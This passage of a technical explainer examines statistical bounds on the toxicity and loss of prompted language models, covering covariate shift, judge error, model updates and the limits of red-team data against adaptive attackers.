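The other two experiments bounded the mean failure rate and the Gini coefficient, not VaR or CVaR. For code generation, Zollo and colleagues gave Code Llama 7B short Python tasks and counted a task as failed only if all ten attempts failed the tests. In 100 trials with 500 validation tasks each, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound on the mean failure rate was tighter than Hoeffding's and close to the rate on the remaining tasks. For medical summaries, Falcon 40B Instruct condensed patients' questions for doctors, and the loss was one minus the overlap with a human summary. The researchers required a Gini coefficient of at most 0.33, using 500 validation questions. The prompt with the best average overlap spread its losses less evenly than the best prompt that met the requirement, so meeting the requirement would mean giving up some average quality for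 more equal results.

The method gave almost no information on the summaries of news articles from two standard collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, where losses averaged 0.80 to 0.85. The conference version of the paper warns that there might be no prompt that passes, but it omits these experiments.

The bounds were so uninformative for two reasons. CVaR is never below the mean, so if the mean loss is 0.825, CVaR must lie between 0.825 and 1, whatever the tail looks like. Also, with 500 queries and one prompt, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound on CVaR at 0.9 puts 55% of its weight on the largest possible loss, so it would be 0.92 even if every summary had a loss of exactly 0.825. More queries would lower the bound, but only towards the true CVaR, which is itself at least 0.825.

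### Tests on newer models

All of these models are now several generations old. No published study appears to have repeated the VaR experiment on a current model, although several have used related methods.

The closest is the guardrail study by Jawad and colleagues, which selected prompts for GPT-5.4-mini but bounded a mean, the share of attacks missed. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) also bounds a mean. To reduce running costs, it looks for the shortest of 25 prompt templates that keeps the error rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct below a limit, testing each template at level δ/25. If no template passes, the researchers use the longest one, which has not passed the test. Farzaneh and Simeone include an example in which the selected prompt must meet several requirements at once.

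Other work measures or controls the tail without choosing a prompt. Abhishek and colleagues calculated CVaR for 11 models but gave no distribution-free bound. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, limit the CVaR of a language model's toxicity by adjusting the system as replies come in. Their guarantee covers the average of the worst losses over a long run and does not certify the system before launch. Karimi and colleagues certified CVaR with a bound of the kind described here, but for programs that a language model wrote. Shi and colleagues tested their newer quantile method on image models and on BERT, an older text classifier.

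The theory does not depend on the model, so there is no reason to expect the bounds to fail on newer models. It is less clear how useful a limit at the 92.5th percentile would be for models that rarely produce toxic text.

### The 95% refers to validation sets

The chatbot rule guarantees that, for at least 95% of the validation sets the company could have drawn, every prompt the company approves has a toxicity score of at most 0.05 on at least 92.5% of queries.

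If the chatbot handles 10,000 queries a day, an approved prompt may produce 750 replies above the limit every day and still meet the guarantee. Because 7.5% is a long-run share, a prompt that fails on exactly 7.5% of queries would exceed 750 on about half of all days. The guarantee does not mean that 95% of users are safe, or that a given reply has a 95% chance of being harmless.

The guarantee also applies to the procedure, and it is weaker than it sounds for any one approved prompt. If 100 companies each test one prompt at δ = 0.05, and 90 of the prompts narrowly break the rule but each have a 5% chance of passing, an average of 4.5 bad prompts will be approved. If the other ten prompts are good and half of them pass, almost half of the 9.5 approvals will be wrong, even though every company followed the procedure correctly. δ limits only how often companies approve a bad prompt, which here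 is 4.5 times in 100 on average. How far to trust a particular approval therefore depends on how likely the candidates were to be good before testing.

This is an extreme case. A prompt far above the limit has much less than a 5% chance of passing, so most wrong approvals involve prompts only slightly above it.

### No individual user gets a guarantee

Zollo and colleagues stress that the guarantee does not extend to each individual in the population. VaR at β = 0.925 leaves out 7.5% of queries by design. Raising β shrinks this share, but the method does not identify whose queries are left out.

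The excluded queries may be concentrated among certain users. Suppose 5% of queries are in a dialect that the model handles badly, and 60% of the replies to them have toxicity scores above 0.05, compared with 1.5% of the replies to all other queries. The overall share is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 1.5%, or about 4.4%, so the prompt would almost certainly pass with 3,500 validation queries. Yet someone who always writes in that dialect would get a toxic reply about 60% of the time.

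A separate bound for the group would reveal the problem. About 175 of the 3,500 queries would be in the dialect, enough for a useful bound at this level, although testing two groups halves the δ available to each. The company has to know which groups to check and be able to recognise them in its data. Jawad and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their study, where the overall share of harmless texts that a filter allows could hide unequal error rates between groups.

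### Changes to the model

The validation losses come from one model with one prompt, so if the provider replaces or alters the model, the bound does not cover the new system. Many routine changes have this effect. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, storing the model's parameters with less precision, replacing the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it, and editing a system prompt.

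Such changes seem to be fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints from 10 providers with hourly requests for more than four months. (An endpoint is the address at which a provider offers one model.) It compared the probabilities each model gave to possible next words and found 37 suspected changes, on 29 of the endpoints. Thirty-four of these affected models with published parameters, where users might expect more stability. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

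Those changes are only suspected, and a small shift in word probabilities may have little effect on toxicity. But the company cannot know that without new measurements. It also cannot always monitor the model this way, because some interfaces do not reveal probabilities. Jawad and colleagues give Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models as examples.

After the provider changes the model, the company can run its old validation queries through the new version and calculate new bounds. These bounds are valid as long as the change did not depend on those queries. Even if the company tests only the prompt already in use, it still needs to correct for all 20 candidates, because it used the same queries to choose that prompt. Repeated testing also raises the risk of a wrong approval. With twelve monthly tests at δ = 0.05, the probability of at least one could be as high as 60%. Running each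 test at δ = 0.05/12 keeps that probability to at most 5% for the year.

The same caution applies to a scoring model that the company accesses through an API, because the losses from two tests are not comparable if the model changes between them.

### Randomness in the replies

The temperature used in validation must match the one used in deployment, because temperature changes the loss distribution. In the chatbot experiment, Zollo and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next word or word fragment, so the bound applies to a chatbot that also uses greedy decoding. For code generation, they used a temperature of 0.8.

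*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that testing with greedy decoding can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to several models. With one greedy reply per request, all but one of the models gave a harmful reply to fewer than 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each request at a temperature of 1.0, 6 to 60 times as many requests received at least one harmful reply.

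Part of this increase comes from the number of attempts, which is a separate issue from temperature. If the deployed chatbot gives one random reply per query, one random reply per validation query is enough. A reply with a probability of one in 1,000 will appear in the validation losses about as often as it does in deployment, and the bound accounts for it correctly. But the bound covers only single replies, and a user who asks the same question 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing such a reply at least once.

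A company that worries about repeated attempts should account for them in the loss. It could generate, say, ten replies to each validation query and use the highest score as that query's loss. The number of validation queries stays the same, but the company must pay for ten times as many replies.

### The bound applies to the score

The bound on toxicity scores covers only what the Detoxify classifier measures. Detoxify looks for offensive language, and it scored the chatbot's reply without seeing the user's question. In one sample exchange from the paper's appendix, a user asks how to commit an act of mass harm, and the model politely offers to help. The reply contains no insult, threat or obscenity, so it would probably get a low score. A prompt could therefore pass the test even if the model politely answers dangerous questions.

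Zollo and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. They note that common measures of overlap with a human text also do not capture the quality of generated writing. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) covers models whose outputs an automatic checker accepts or rejects. Its guarantee likewise holds only with respect to the checker, and harms the checker does not test for need other safeguards.

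For a judge that simply flags replies as harmful or not, the size of the error is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, r the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake, and q the true share of harmful replies. The judge then flags a share f = qs + (1 − q)r of all replies. Solving for q gives

q = (f − r) / (s − r).

The table shows the true share of harmful replies when the judge flags exactly 7.5% of them.

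| Harmful replies flagged (s) | Harmless replies flagged (r) | True share of harmful replies (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 1% | 6.9% |
| 60% | 1% | 11.0% |
| 30% | 1% | 22.4% |

If the judge misses many harmful replies, the true rate of harmful replies can be 22% even when the 7.5% limit is valid for the rate the judge measures. A judge that flags too many harmless replies makes the test too strict, so the company may reject good prompts. More validation queries fix neither problem, because they only make the estimate of f more precise.

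*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for these errors when the aim is to certify that a failure rate is below a limit. The method estimates s and r from a small set of replies labelled by people, then adjusts the cut-off for the much larger set labelled only by the judge, allowing for the uncertainty in both estimates. For continuous scores and tail measures, *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) instead calibrates the scores to human ratings.

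Choosing among many prompts makes the problem worse, because the judge's error rates may differ between prompts. For example, a prompt that asks for a warm and polite tone could make harmful replies harder for the judge to recognise. Selecting prompts with low scores then favours those whose harmful replies the judge misses, as well as those that produce fewer harmful replies. The company should therefore have people read a sample of replies from the prompt it intends to deploy, including some with low scores.

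### The fewest queries that can bound a rare event

A limit at the 92.5th percentile does not constrain a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies. To cover it, the company needs to bound VaR at β = 0.999, and any distribution-free method needs a minimum number of queries to do that.

The best available bound from n losses is the largest of them. It is too low only if all n losses lie below Q(β), which happens with probability at most βⁿ. The bound is valid if βⁿ ≤ δ, so the company needs

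n ≥ ln δ / ln β.

With fewer queries than the minimum, no other method can give a better bound. Suppose a prompt has the largest possible loss on a share of queries slightly above 1 − β and zero loss on the rest, so its VaR at β is the largest possible loss. If n is below the minimum and that share is close enough to 1 − β, a sample contains only zeros with probability greater than δ. Any method that reports a bound below the largest possible loss after seeing only zeros would therefore be wrong with probability greater than δ.

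The next table gives the minimum for δ = 0.05, with one prompt and with δ divided among 20.

| Level β | Failures left out | One prompt | 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.925 | 75 in 1,000 | 39 | 77 |
| 0.99 | 10 in 1,000 | 299 | 597 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,989 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 59,912 |

For a single prompt at δ = 0.05, bounding the β-quantile takes about 3/(1 − β) queries, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Testing 20 prompts doubles the requirement. The 3,500 queries in the chatbot experiment were therefore enough to bound the 0.999 quantile for one prompt, but with 20 prompts they were enough only for quantiles up to about 0.9983.

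These are minimum figures, and a company that collects only the minimum will reject many good prompts. With 2,995 queries, a single reply above α fails a prompt. A prompt that exceeds α on one query in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would fail 78% of the time, and one that exceeds it on one query in 10,000 would still fail about a quarter of the time. Allowing one bad reply in the sample raises the requirement to about 4,740 queries.

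Bounds on the whole curve need more data. To bound the 99.9th percentile of one prompt's loss at δ = 0.05, the Berk–Jones bound needs roughly 7,000 queries, and the closed-form Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound needs about 1.5 million.

Bounding CVaR at this level takes even more queries. With 2,995 queries, the curve reaches at most about 0.999 at the largest observed loss. Every quantile above that level is set to the largest possible loss, so the bound on CVaR at 0.999 is also the largest possible loss, even if every observed loss was zero. In general, with n queries, the bound on CVaR at level β puts a weight of at least about ln(1/δ) / (n(1 − β)) on the largest possible loss. Reducing this weight to 10% takes about 30,000 queries for one prompt and 60,000 for each of 20 prompts, or 1.2 million replies in total.

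## When deployment queries differ from validation queries

A bound calculated from validation losses applies only to the mix of queries in the validation set, and the mix users send often changes after launch. In the earlier dialect example, toxicity scores exceeded 0.05 on 60% of replies to queries in one dialect and 1.5% of other replies. With 5% of queries in the dialect, about 4.4% of all replies exceeded 0.05, well within the chatbot company's limit of 7.5%. If the company then launches in a region where 20% of queries are in the dialect, the share becomes 0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 1.5% = 13.2%.

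The failure probability δ doesn't cover this error, because it only allows for an unlucky draw from the old mix. With 3,500 validation queries, the prompt would pass almost every time. Collecting more queries from the old mix would make the wrong approval even more likely.

### Covariate shift

Zollo and colleagues extend their method to one kind of change, covariate shift, in which the mix of queries changes but the distribution of losses for any given query does not. The validation queries come from a source distribution and the deployment queries from a target distribution. The company has losses for the source queries, but it has only the text of the target queries.

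Their example is a hospital that wants a model to summarise clinical notes. It has notes and human-written summaries from another hospital, but its own notes have no summaries. The season may change how many notes concern flu or heat exhaustion, but a good summary of a given note is assumed to be the same at both hospitals.

That assumption would be false if doctors at the second hospital wanted every summary to include medication doses and doctors at the first did not. A summary that left out the doses would then have a higher loss at the second hospital, even if the note were the same. Unscored notes cannot reveal this problem because they have no losses attached.

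Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, tested a related method both when the covariate-shift assumption held and when it probably did not. They divided bank-fraud data into three groups that differed only by covariate shift, and set a 5% limit on false alarms. Ignoring the shift led to about twice that rate in one group, while adjusting for it kept the rate within the limit in nearly every case. They then adjusted a mixed collection of images to resemble one style at a time, such as paintings or clip art. The error limit held for only two of the six styles, and they attribute the four failures to a violation of the assumption. The adjustment still brought the error rate closer to the limit in those four.

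### Importance weights and rejection sampling

The importance weight of a query x is

w\*(x) = d_T(x) / d_S(x),

where d_T and d_S are its probabilities (or densities) under the target and source distributions. In the dialect example, the weight is 0.20/0.05 = 4 for queries in the dialect and 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84 for the others.

For real text, the company has to estimate the weights. Zollo and colleagues' method has five steps, the first three of which come largely from earlier work by Sangdon Park and colleagues:

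1. **Train a classifier to tell source queries from target queries.** If it learns from equal numbers of each and gives a query probability c of being a target query, the estimated weight is c/(1 − c).
2. **Calculate an interval for each weight.** Sort the queries into bins by estimated weight, and use Clopper–Pearson bounds on the share of each distribution that falls in each bin. Dividing the upper bound for the target by the lower bound for the source gives the top of the interval, and the reverse gives the bottom. A small constant E allows for variation within a bin. All the intervals are correct together with probability at least 1 − δ_w.
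3. **Keep some of the source examples by rejection sampling.** Let ŵ(x) be the midpoint of the interval and b a number at least as large as every ŵ(x). Keep each example with probability ŵ(x)/b.
4. **Bound the quantile function of what remains.** Build a CDF lower bound G from the kept losses at level δ, with any of the methods described earlier.
5. **Lower G to allow for errors in the weights.** Subtract ε/(1 − ε), where ε is the width of the widest weight interval (not the Kolmogorov–Smirnov margin), and calculate the risk measure from the lowered curve.

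With exact weights and b = 4, the company would keep all 175 dialect queries in its validation set and about 700 of the other 3,325. The dialect then makes up 20% of the sample, as it does in the new region. About 13.2% of the kept replies exceed 0.05, so the prompt correctly fails.

The expected sample size is n/b, because true weights average 1 over the source distribution. Here it falls from 3,500 to 875, which doubles the Kolmogorov–Smirnov margin. The loss of data can be much worse even when the shift affects only a small group. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example in which a group makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target. The group's weight is 21, so rejection sampling keeps only about 5% of the data.

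The final bound can fail if a weight interval is wrong or if G is wrong, so it holds with probability at least 1 − δ_w − δ. If both are set to 0.05, the bound holds with probability at least 90%. A company testing m prompts needs to divide only δ among them, because the weights depend only on the queries.

The examples to keep are chosen at random, so two analysts with the same data can get different bounds. The company should therefore draw the sample once rather than redrawing until a prompt passes.

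The intervals also depend on the assumption, in Step 2, that the two densities vary smoothly, where E sets the degree of smoothness required. Almeida and colleagues note that there is no theory for choosing E or the number of bins, and they instead treat their estimated weights as accurate.

### Checking the correction

The kept examples come from a distribution close but not identical to the target. The proof has to show that the two loss CDFs differ by at most ε/(1 − ε) at every loss t.

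Let A\* be the average of w\*(x) over the source distribution, counting only queries with a loss of at most t and treating the rest as zero. Let C\* be the same average for losses above t, and let A and C be the corresponding averages of ŵ(x). Since A\* + C\* = 1, the target CDF at t is A\*, and the CDF of the kept examples is A/(A + C). Their difference is

A/(A + C) − A\* = [ (A − A\*)C\* − (C − C\*)A\* ] / (A + C).

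Each weight is wrong by at most ε, so A − A\* and C − C\* are each at most ε in size. The numerator is then at most ε(C\* + A\*) = ε, and the denominator is at least 1 − ε. The claim therefore holds whenever ε is below 1.

The printed version has several slips. The most important is the formula for the lowered curve,

min{ G − ε/(1 − ε), 0 },

which appears in both the preprint and the conference version by Zollo and colleagues. This expression is never above zero. It is a valid lower bound on a CDF, but a useless one, because it makes every quantile bound equal to the largest possible loss. The formula needs a maximum, which replaces negative values with zero. The experiment produced a bound far below the largest possible loss, so the calculation evidently did not follow the printed formula. The proof's last lines also place the lower bound above the true CDF and give the probability as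 1 − δ, omitting δ_w. These slips do not affect the method.

The correction is larger than it needs to be. Since ŵ(x) is the midpoint of its interval, its error is at most ε/2. Pournaderi also proves that the gap between the CDFs is no larger than the average error in the weights over the source distribution. This average can be far smaller than the maximum error when only a rare group has an uncertain weight.

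In the dialect example, suppose the company finds 500 dialect queries among 10,000 source queries and 2,000 among 10,000 target queries. With δ_w = 0.05, the interval for the dialect's weight runs from about 3.5 to 4.6. Its width is more than 1, so the correction ε/(1 − ε) gives no bound. But the dialect is only 5% of the source, and the weight of the other queries is known to within about 0.015. The average error is therefore at most about 0.045, and lowering the curve by that amount would be enough.

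### What the correction does to tail bounds

Lowering the curve by c = ε/(1 − ε) replaces the bound at level p with the old bound at level p + c. The median bound becomes the old bound at level 0.5 + c, which may still be a low loss. In the tail, the only higher quantile on the old curve may be the largest possible loss.

For CVaR, the correction alone puts a weight of c/(1 − β) on the largest possible loss, up to a limit of 100%.

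| Widest interval ε | Correction c | Level used to bound the median | Weight on largest loss, CVaR at 0.9 | Weight on largest loss, CVaR at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.51 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.52 | 20% | 41% |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.55 | 53% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.61 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.75 | 100% | 100% |

With ε = 0.10, the bound on CVaR at 0.9 would be 1 even if every observed loss were zero. Switching from Kolmogorov–Smirnov to Berk–Jones would not help, because the correction lowers the curve by the same amount everywhere. Scoring more replies would not help either, since c depends only on how precisely the company knows the weights.

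The chatbot rule, which limits VaR at 0.925, requires c below 0.075 and so ε below 0.07. In the dialect example, getting ε that low would take more than 2.5 million queries from each distribution. The method is therefore much better suited to a median than to the tail measures that motivated quantile risk control, unless the shift is mild or the company uses a smaller correction, such as the average error.

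### The red-team experiment

Zollo and colleagues tested the method on red-team queries, which people write to try to make a model produce harmful replies. As the source, they used 40,000 scored queries from the Anthropic dataset in the chatbot experiment. As the target, they used 38,961 queries from Anthropic's red-team dataset, which they treated as unscored. They again used Flan-T5-XXL as the model and scored toxicity with Detoxify. They aimed to bound the median toxicity for one prompt chosen beforehand, so they didn't need to correct for several prompts.

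The classifier was a small neural network that took numerical representations of the queries as input. The preprint reports training it on 8,000 queries, roughly 10% of the total, while the conference version reports using 20% of each distribution. The researchers used five bins for the weight intervals and calculated a Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound with δ = δ_w = 0.05.

| Quantity | Median toxicity |
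|---|---|
| Bound from ordinary queries, unadjusted | 0.00078 |
| Bound adjusted for the shift | 0.01541 |
| Measured on held-out red-team queries | 0.00083 |

The unadjusted bound failed, but only by 0.00005 on a scale from 0 to 1. No realistic limit on toxicity would fall between 0.00078 and 0.00083, so the failure would not have changed any decision.

The adjusted bound held, but it was about 19 times the measured median. Both numbers are small, so this is less of a problem than it sounds. As Zollo and colleagues point out, the bound is low enough to approve the prompt at a limit of α = 0.025. But the prompt would fail at a limit of 0.01, even though its measured median is less than a tenth of that. The bound would also be of little use for comparing two prompts whose medians differ by less than 0.01.

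A low median is weak reassurance about hostile queries, because up to half of the replies could be highly toxic without raising the median. The experiment also makes only one comparison, so it cannot show whether the bound holds 90% of the time.

Detoxify needs no reference answers, so a company in this position could more simply run its prompt on target queries, score the replies and calculate an ordinary bound, without estimating weights or applying a correction. The researchers used Detoxify on red-team queries to measure the median in the last row of the table. With 500 scored target queries, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound on the median is the 278th smallest loss.

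Zollo and colleagues suggest that scores may be missing because human annotation is expensive or because the queries are too objectionable to show to annotators. The adjustment is worth considering in those cases, or when the loss needs a reference summary from a doctor. Scoring even a few hundred target replies, where possible, is probably a better use of effort.

### Weighting losses instead of discarding them

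Later work on covariate shift mostly keeps all the source data. Almeida and colleagues use the identity

E_target[L] = E_source[w\*(X) L],

where L is the loss on query X. They multiply each source loss by its weight and apply a bound for means. In their fraud tests, this missed fewer frauds than rejection sampling at the same limit on false alarms. The drawback is that a weighted loss can be as large as the largest weight, which makes its mean harder to bound.

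Their method controls a mean, but it can also test whether the VaR at a single level β is at most α. The company sets the loss to 1 when a reply's toxicity exceeds α and 0 otherwise, then tests whether the weighted mean loss could exceed 1 − β. In principle, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula extends this to CVaR, because it gives an upper bound on CVaR for any cut-off t fixed in advance. A weighted bound on the mean excess over t would then bound CVaR under the shift, though loosely if t is poorly chosen.

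Pournaderi's method bounds a single quantile directly. It sorts the source losses, adds up their weights instead of counting the losses, and takes a quantile slightly above the desired level to allow for sampling error. The size of this margin depends mainly on the average weight over the 1 − β share of target cases with the highest weights. In the example with the small group, that average is 5.2 at β = 0.95, compared with a maximum weight of 21.

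Rejection sampling can still do better sometimes, because it permits an exact binomial bound. At δ = 0.05, Pournaderi's approximate rule favours weighting when the average over those cases is below about 0.45 times the maximum weight. The weights can also be capped. In the same example, a cap of 1 largely ignores the small group and adds an error of about 0.01, but it lets rejection sampling keep nearly all the data instead of 5%. This was the best cap for rejection sampling with 5,000 scored examples or fewer.

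Pournaderi also handles uncertain weights without a constant correction. The method cautiously assigns each loss at or below a threshold the lower end of its weight interval, and each loss above the threshold the upper end. With the dialect intervals from 10,000 queries of each kind, this raises the estimated share of replies with loss above 0.05 from 13.2% to about 15%, before allowing for sampling error. The widest-interval correction gave no bound from the same data.

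Other recent papers cover parts of the problem. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) and *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) both use importance weights to control an average loss. The first requires bounded weights and warns that truncating large ones generally adds bias. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls CVaR directly, but its guarantee does not cover a shift. It also requires losses that move in one direction as a setting changes, so it cannot be used to choose from a list of prompts. Of these methods, only the one from Zollo and colleagues bounds the whole loss distribution after a shift.

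### Adaptive attackers

Even the adjusted guarantee requires the unscored target queries to be independent draws from the deployment distribution. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that samples from a truly adversarial distribution are unlikely to be available, because such a distribution "would not be adversarial if it was easily anticipated". Red-team data record what one group of people tried at one time, and the people who wrote these queries were attacking Anthropic's models, not Flan-T5.

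An attacker can adapt to the system the company deploys. Suppose a prompt leads to a harmful reply on one query in 1,000. An attacker who finds one of those queries can send it repeatedly or publish it, and nearly every reply to it may be harmful. The bound limits how common such queries are in the sampled mix, but it doesn't rule them out.

Importance weights cannot solve this problem. If attackers send only one type of query, and that type makes up one in 1,000 source queries, its weight is 1,000 and rejection sampling keeps an average of 3.5 out of 3,500 examples. If they send text that never occurs in the source distribution, no finite weight exists. Attackers can also base each query on earlier replies, so the queries are no longer independent.

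A bound on red-team queries is still a useful stress test, because it covers the risk from similar attacks by similar people. Zollo and colleagues go too far in suggesting that such a bound should let a company "reassure all interested stakeholders" that it has thoroughly vetted the model.

Chen and colleagues' method does cover adversaries. It withholds replies whose automatic toxicity score exceeds a cut-off. After each round of deployment, it compares the actual loss with a target and adjusts the cut-off. The guarantee holds for any sequence of bounded losses, even if an adversary sees the current cut-off before choosing the next loss.

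In a test with Llama 3.2 3B, the target for CVaR at level 0.85 was 0.1, and replies were selected to be increasingly toxic over time. The controller lowered its cut-off and kept CVaR close to the target. But the method needs the true loss after every round, which a company may not have if people must judge the replies. The guarantee also tightens slowly. The constants in the proof imply that the guaranteed limit on CVaR in this setting is still more than 0.15 above the target after 10,000 rounds.

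## Newer methods that aim for tighter bounds

Quantile risk control bounds every quantile of the loss distribution, so the company can derive a bound on any risk measure from these bounds. This flexibility makes the bound on each measure looser than necessary. Three later methods aim for tighter bounds. The most recent is closely related to a bound on the mean that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005 and that mathematicians proved valid only in July 2026.

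### Where the slack comes from

In the earlier example with 100 losses (0.02 on 80 queries, 0.2 on 15 and 0.6 on 5), the sample mean is 0.076 and the Berk–Jones bound on the mean is 0.161, which is 0.085 higher. The textbook margin of 1.645 standard errors would be only 0.022.

The textbook margin is approximate, which accounts for part of the gap. The rest arises because the Berk–Jones curve has to be correct at every quantile level. If a sample makes the middle of the distribution look better than it is and the tail look worse, the two errors can cancel in the mean, but the curve still fails.

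*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* likewise attributes the slack to covering every weight function ψ at once. Snell and colleagues' VaR-interval bounds have very low failure rates, which fits this explanation.

### Tuning the heights for one measure

Deng and colleagues keep the curve but choose its heights b_1 to b_n for a particular risk measure. A program adjusts the heights in small steps to lower the weighted sum of sorted losses that gives the bound. The heights must still satisfy the usual condition that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rank is at or above its height. A small neural network generates the heights. Its output can slightly violate this condition, so a final step lowers all the heights by the same amount, just enough to satisfy it.

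The program minimises a sum that contains the losses, so tuning the heights requires loss data. As with truncation, the company must fix the heights before it sees the validation losses, so it should tune them on separate data, such as losses from an earlier version of the chatbot.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on a model that estimates the probability that an online comment is toxic. The loss was the squared error of that estimate, and the sample was 100 comments that mention black women. The last column gives the bound on the mean from the curve adapted to CVaR.

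| Heights | CVaR at 0.75 | VaR-interval, 0.5 to 0.9 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berk–Jones | 0.912 | 0.381 | 0.25 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones | 0.864 | 0.343 | 0.50 |
| Tuned | 0.855 | 0.327 | 0.23 |

For CVaR, tuning improved on truncation by less than 0.01. It has a clearer advantage outside the target range, where its curve remains useful, whereas truncation doubled the bound on the mean.

The gain was larger for differences between groups. With 100 comments from each of four groups defined by race and gender, the closed-form Kolmogorov–Smirnov margin bounded the largest gap between group medians at 0.909, Berk–Jones at 0.075 and tuned heights at 0.016. The measured gap was below 0.0001. With 200 comments per group, the Berk–Jones and tuned bounds fell to 0.007 and 0.003.

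### Lower bounds and the Gini coefficient

For group gaps and the Gini coefficient, the company also needs lower bounds on the quantiles. It can get these from the same heights, calculated at δ/2. Deng and colleagues' lemma covers each curve only separately, although they present their construction as a way to avoid halving δ.

If Q_U and Q_L are the upper and lower bounds on the quantile function, then

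Gini ≤ ∫₀¹ 2p Q_U(p) dp / ∫₀¹ Q_L(p) dp − 1.

This bound can be extremely loose. The 100 losses in the example have a Gini coefficient of 0.63, but with Kolmogorov–Smirnov curves at δ/2 = 0.025, the formula gives a bound of about 11, and a Gini coefficient cannot exceed 1. Berk–Jones curves also give a bound well above 1. The bound is loose because the formula divides the highest plausible numerator by the lowest plausible mean, and no single distribution could have both. It is more useful when few losses are close to zero, because the mean is then known with a smaller relative error.

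### Estimating the risk directly

*Conformal Tail Risk Control* abandons the curve. It estimates the risk measure from the sample and adds a margin based on the normal distribution. The estimate is an L-statistic, the statistical term for a weighted sum of order statistics. For CVaR, the bound is

sample CVaR at β + z σ̂ / √n,

where z is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution (1.645 for δ = 0.05) and

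σ̂ = (standard deviation of max(X_i, X(k))) / (1 − β), with k = nβ rounded up.

Taking the maximum replaces every loss below the sample VaR with the sample VaR, so variation among the low losses does not affect the margin. In the 100-loss example with β = 0.8, the sample VaR is 0.02, which is also the lowest loss, so taking the maximum changes none of the losses. The standard deviation is 0.137, which makes σ̂ about 0.68 and the margin 0.11. The bound on CVaR is 0.41, compared with 0.605 for Berk–Jones and 0.79 for Kolmogorov–Smirnov.

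The paper uses this bound to correct for errors in automatic toxicity scores. For each query, the language model writes several replies, and the system keeps those whose machine score is below a cut-off. The loss for the query is the worst human rating among the kept replies. Raising the cut-off keeps more replies, so the loss cannot fall. The researchers start at the lowest cut-off and raise it until the bound on the risk would exceed α. The human ratings determine which machine score is low enough, even if the two scales disagree. In deployment, the system samples replies until one scores below the cut-off, without further human ratings.

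The experiments used 10,000 queries and up to 32 replies per query from Llama 2 7B. Scores from the original Detoxify classifier were used in place of new human ratings, and versions of Detoxify retrained on biased data supplied the machine scores. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. With δ = 0.05, the L-statistic bound and both curve-based bounds kept CVaR within its limit on held-out queries. The L-statistic bound came closest to the limit, so the system had to sample the fewest replies, and its advantage grew as β rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The paper shows these comparisons only in charts, without numerical values.

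The evidence on Berk–Jones is also limited. The researchers ran it only three times, compared with 15 for the other methods, because they found its critical value slow to compute. This value depends only on n and δ, so they could have computed it once and reused it for every run.

### Guarantees that hold only for large samples

The paper's introduction describes its guarantees as finite-sample, but its theorem is asymptotic. A finite-sample guarantee keeps the failure probability at or below δ at every sample size, while an asymptotic one does so only in the limit as n grows and does not specify how large n must be. The theorem also assumes a continuous loss distribution, which ratings on a short scale do not have.

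For prompt B, this bound fails on the 13% of 50-query samples that contain none of the prompt's bad replies, as does the textbook interval for the mean. In those samples σ̂ is zero and the bound on CVaR at 0.9 is 0.025, although the true value is 0.375.

A sample of 500 queries will almost certainly include some of prompt B's failures. But if a prompt fails on only one query in 1,000, 61% of samples of that size contain no failures. How well the approximation works therefore depends on the part of the distribution the company knows least about.

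### Counting future losses between the sorted ones

Shi and colleagues aim for a bound that is nearly as tight but holds at every sample size. They bound the risk on a finite set of m future queries rather than over the whole population.

The n sorted validation losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins, and each of the m future losses falls into one of them. If there are no ties, every possible combination of bin counts is equally likely before any losses are seen, whatever the loss distribution. This is because all n + m losses are independent draws from the same distribution, so any n positions in the combined ranking are equally likely to belong to the validation losses.

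For each possible set of counts, the method sets every future loss to the top of its bin and calculates the risk. The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of these results. With validation losses of 0.10 and 0.30, two future queries and the mean as the risk measure, there are six possible sets of counts.

| Below 0.10 | From 0.10 to 0.30 | Above 0.30 | Mean after moving losses up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
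| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |

For δ = 0.5, the bound is the third-smallest value, 0.30. With realistic values of n and m, there are far too many possibilities to list, so the researchers sample them at random.

### Results on images and text

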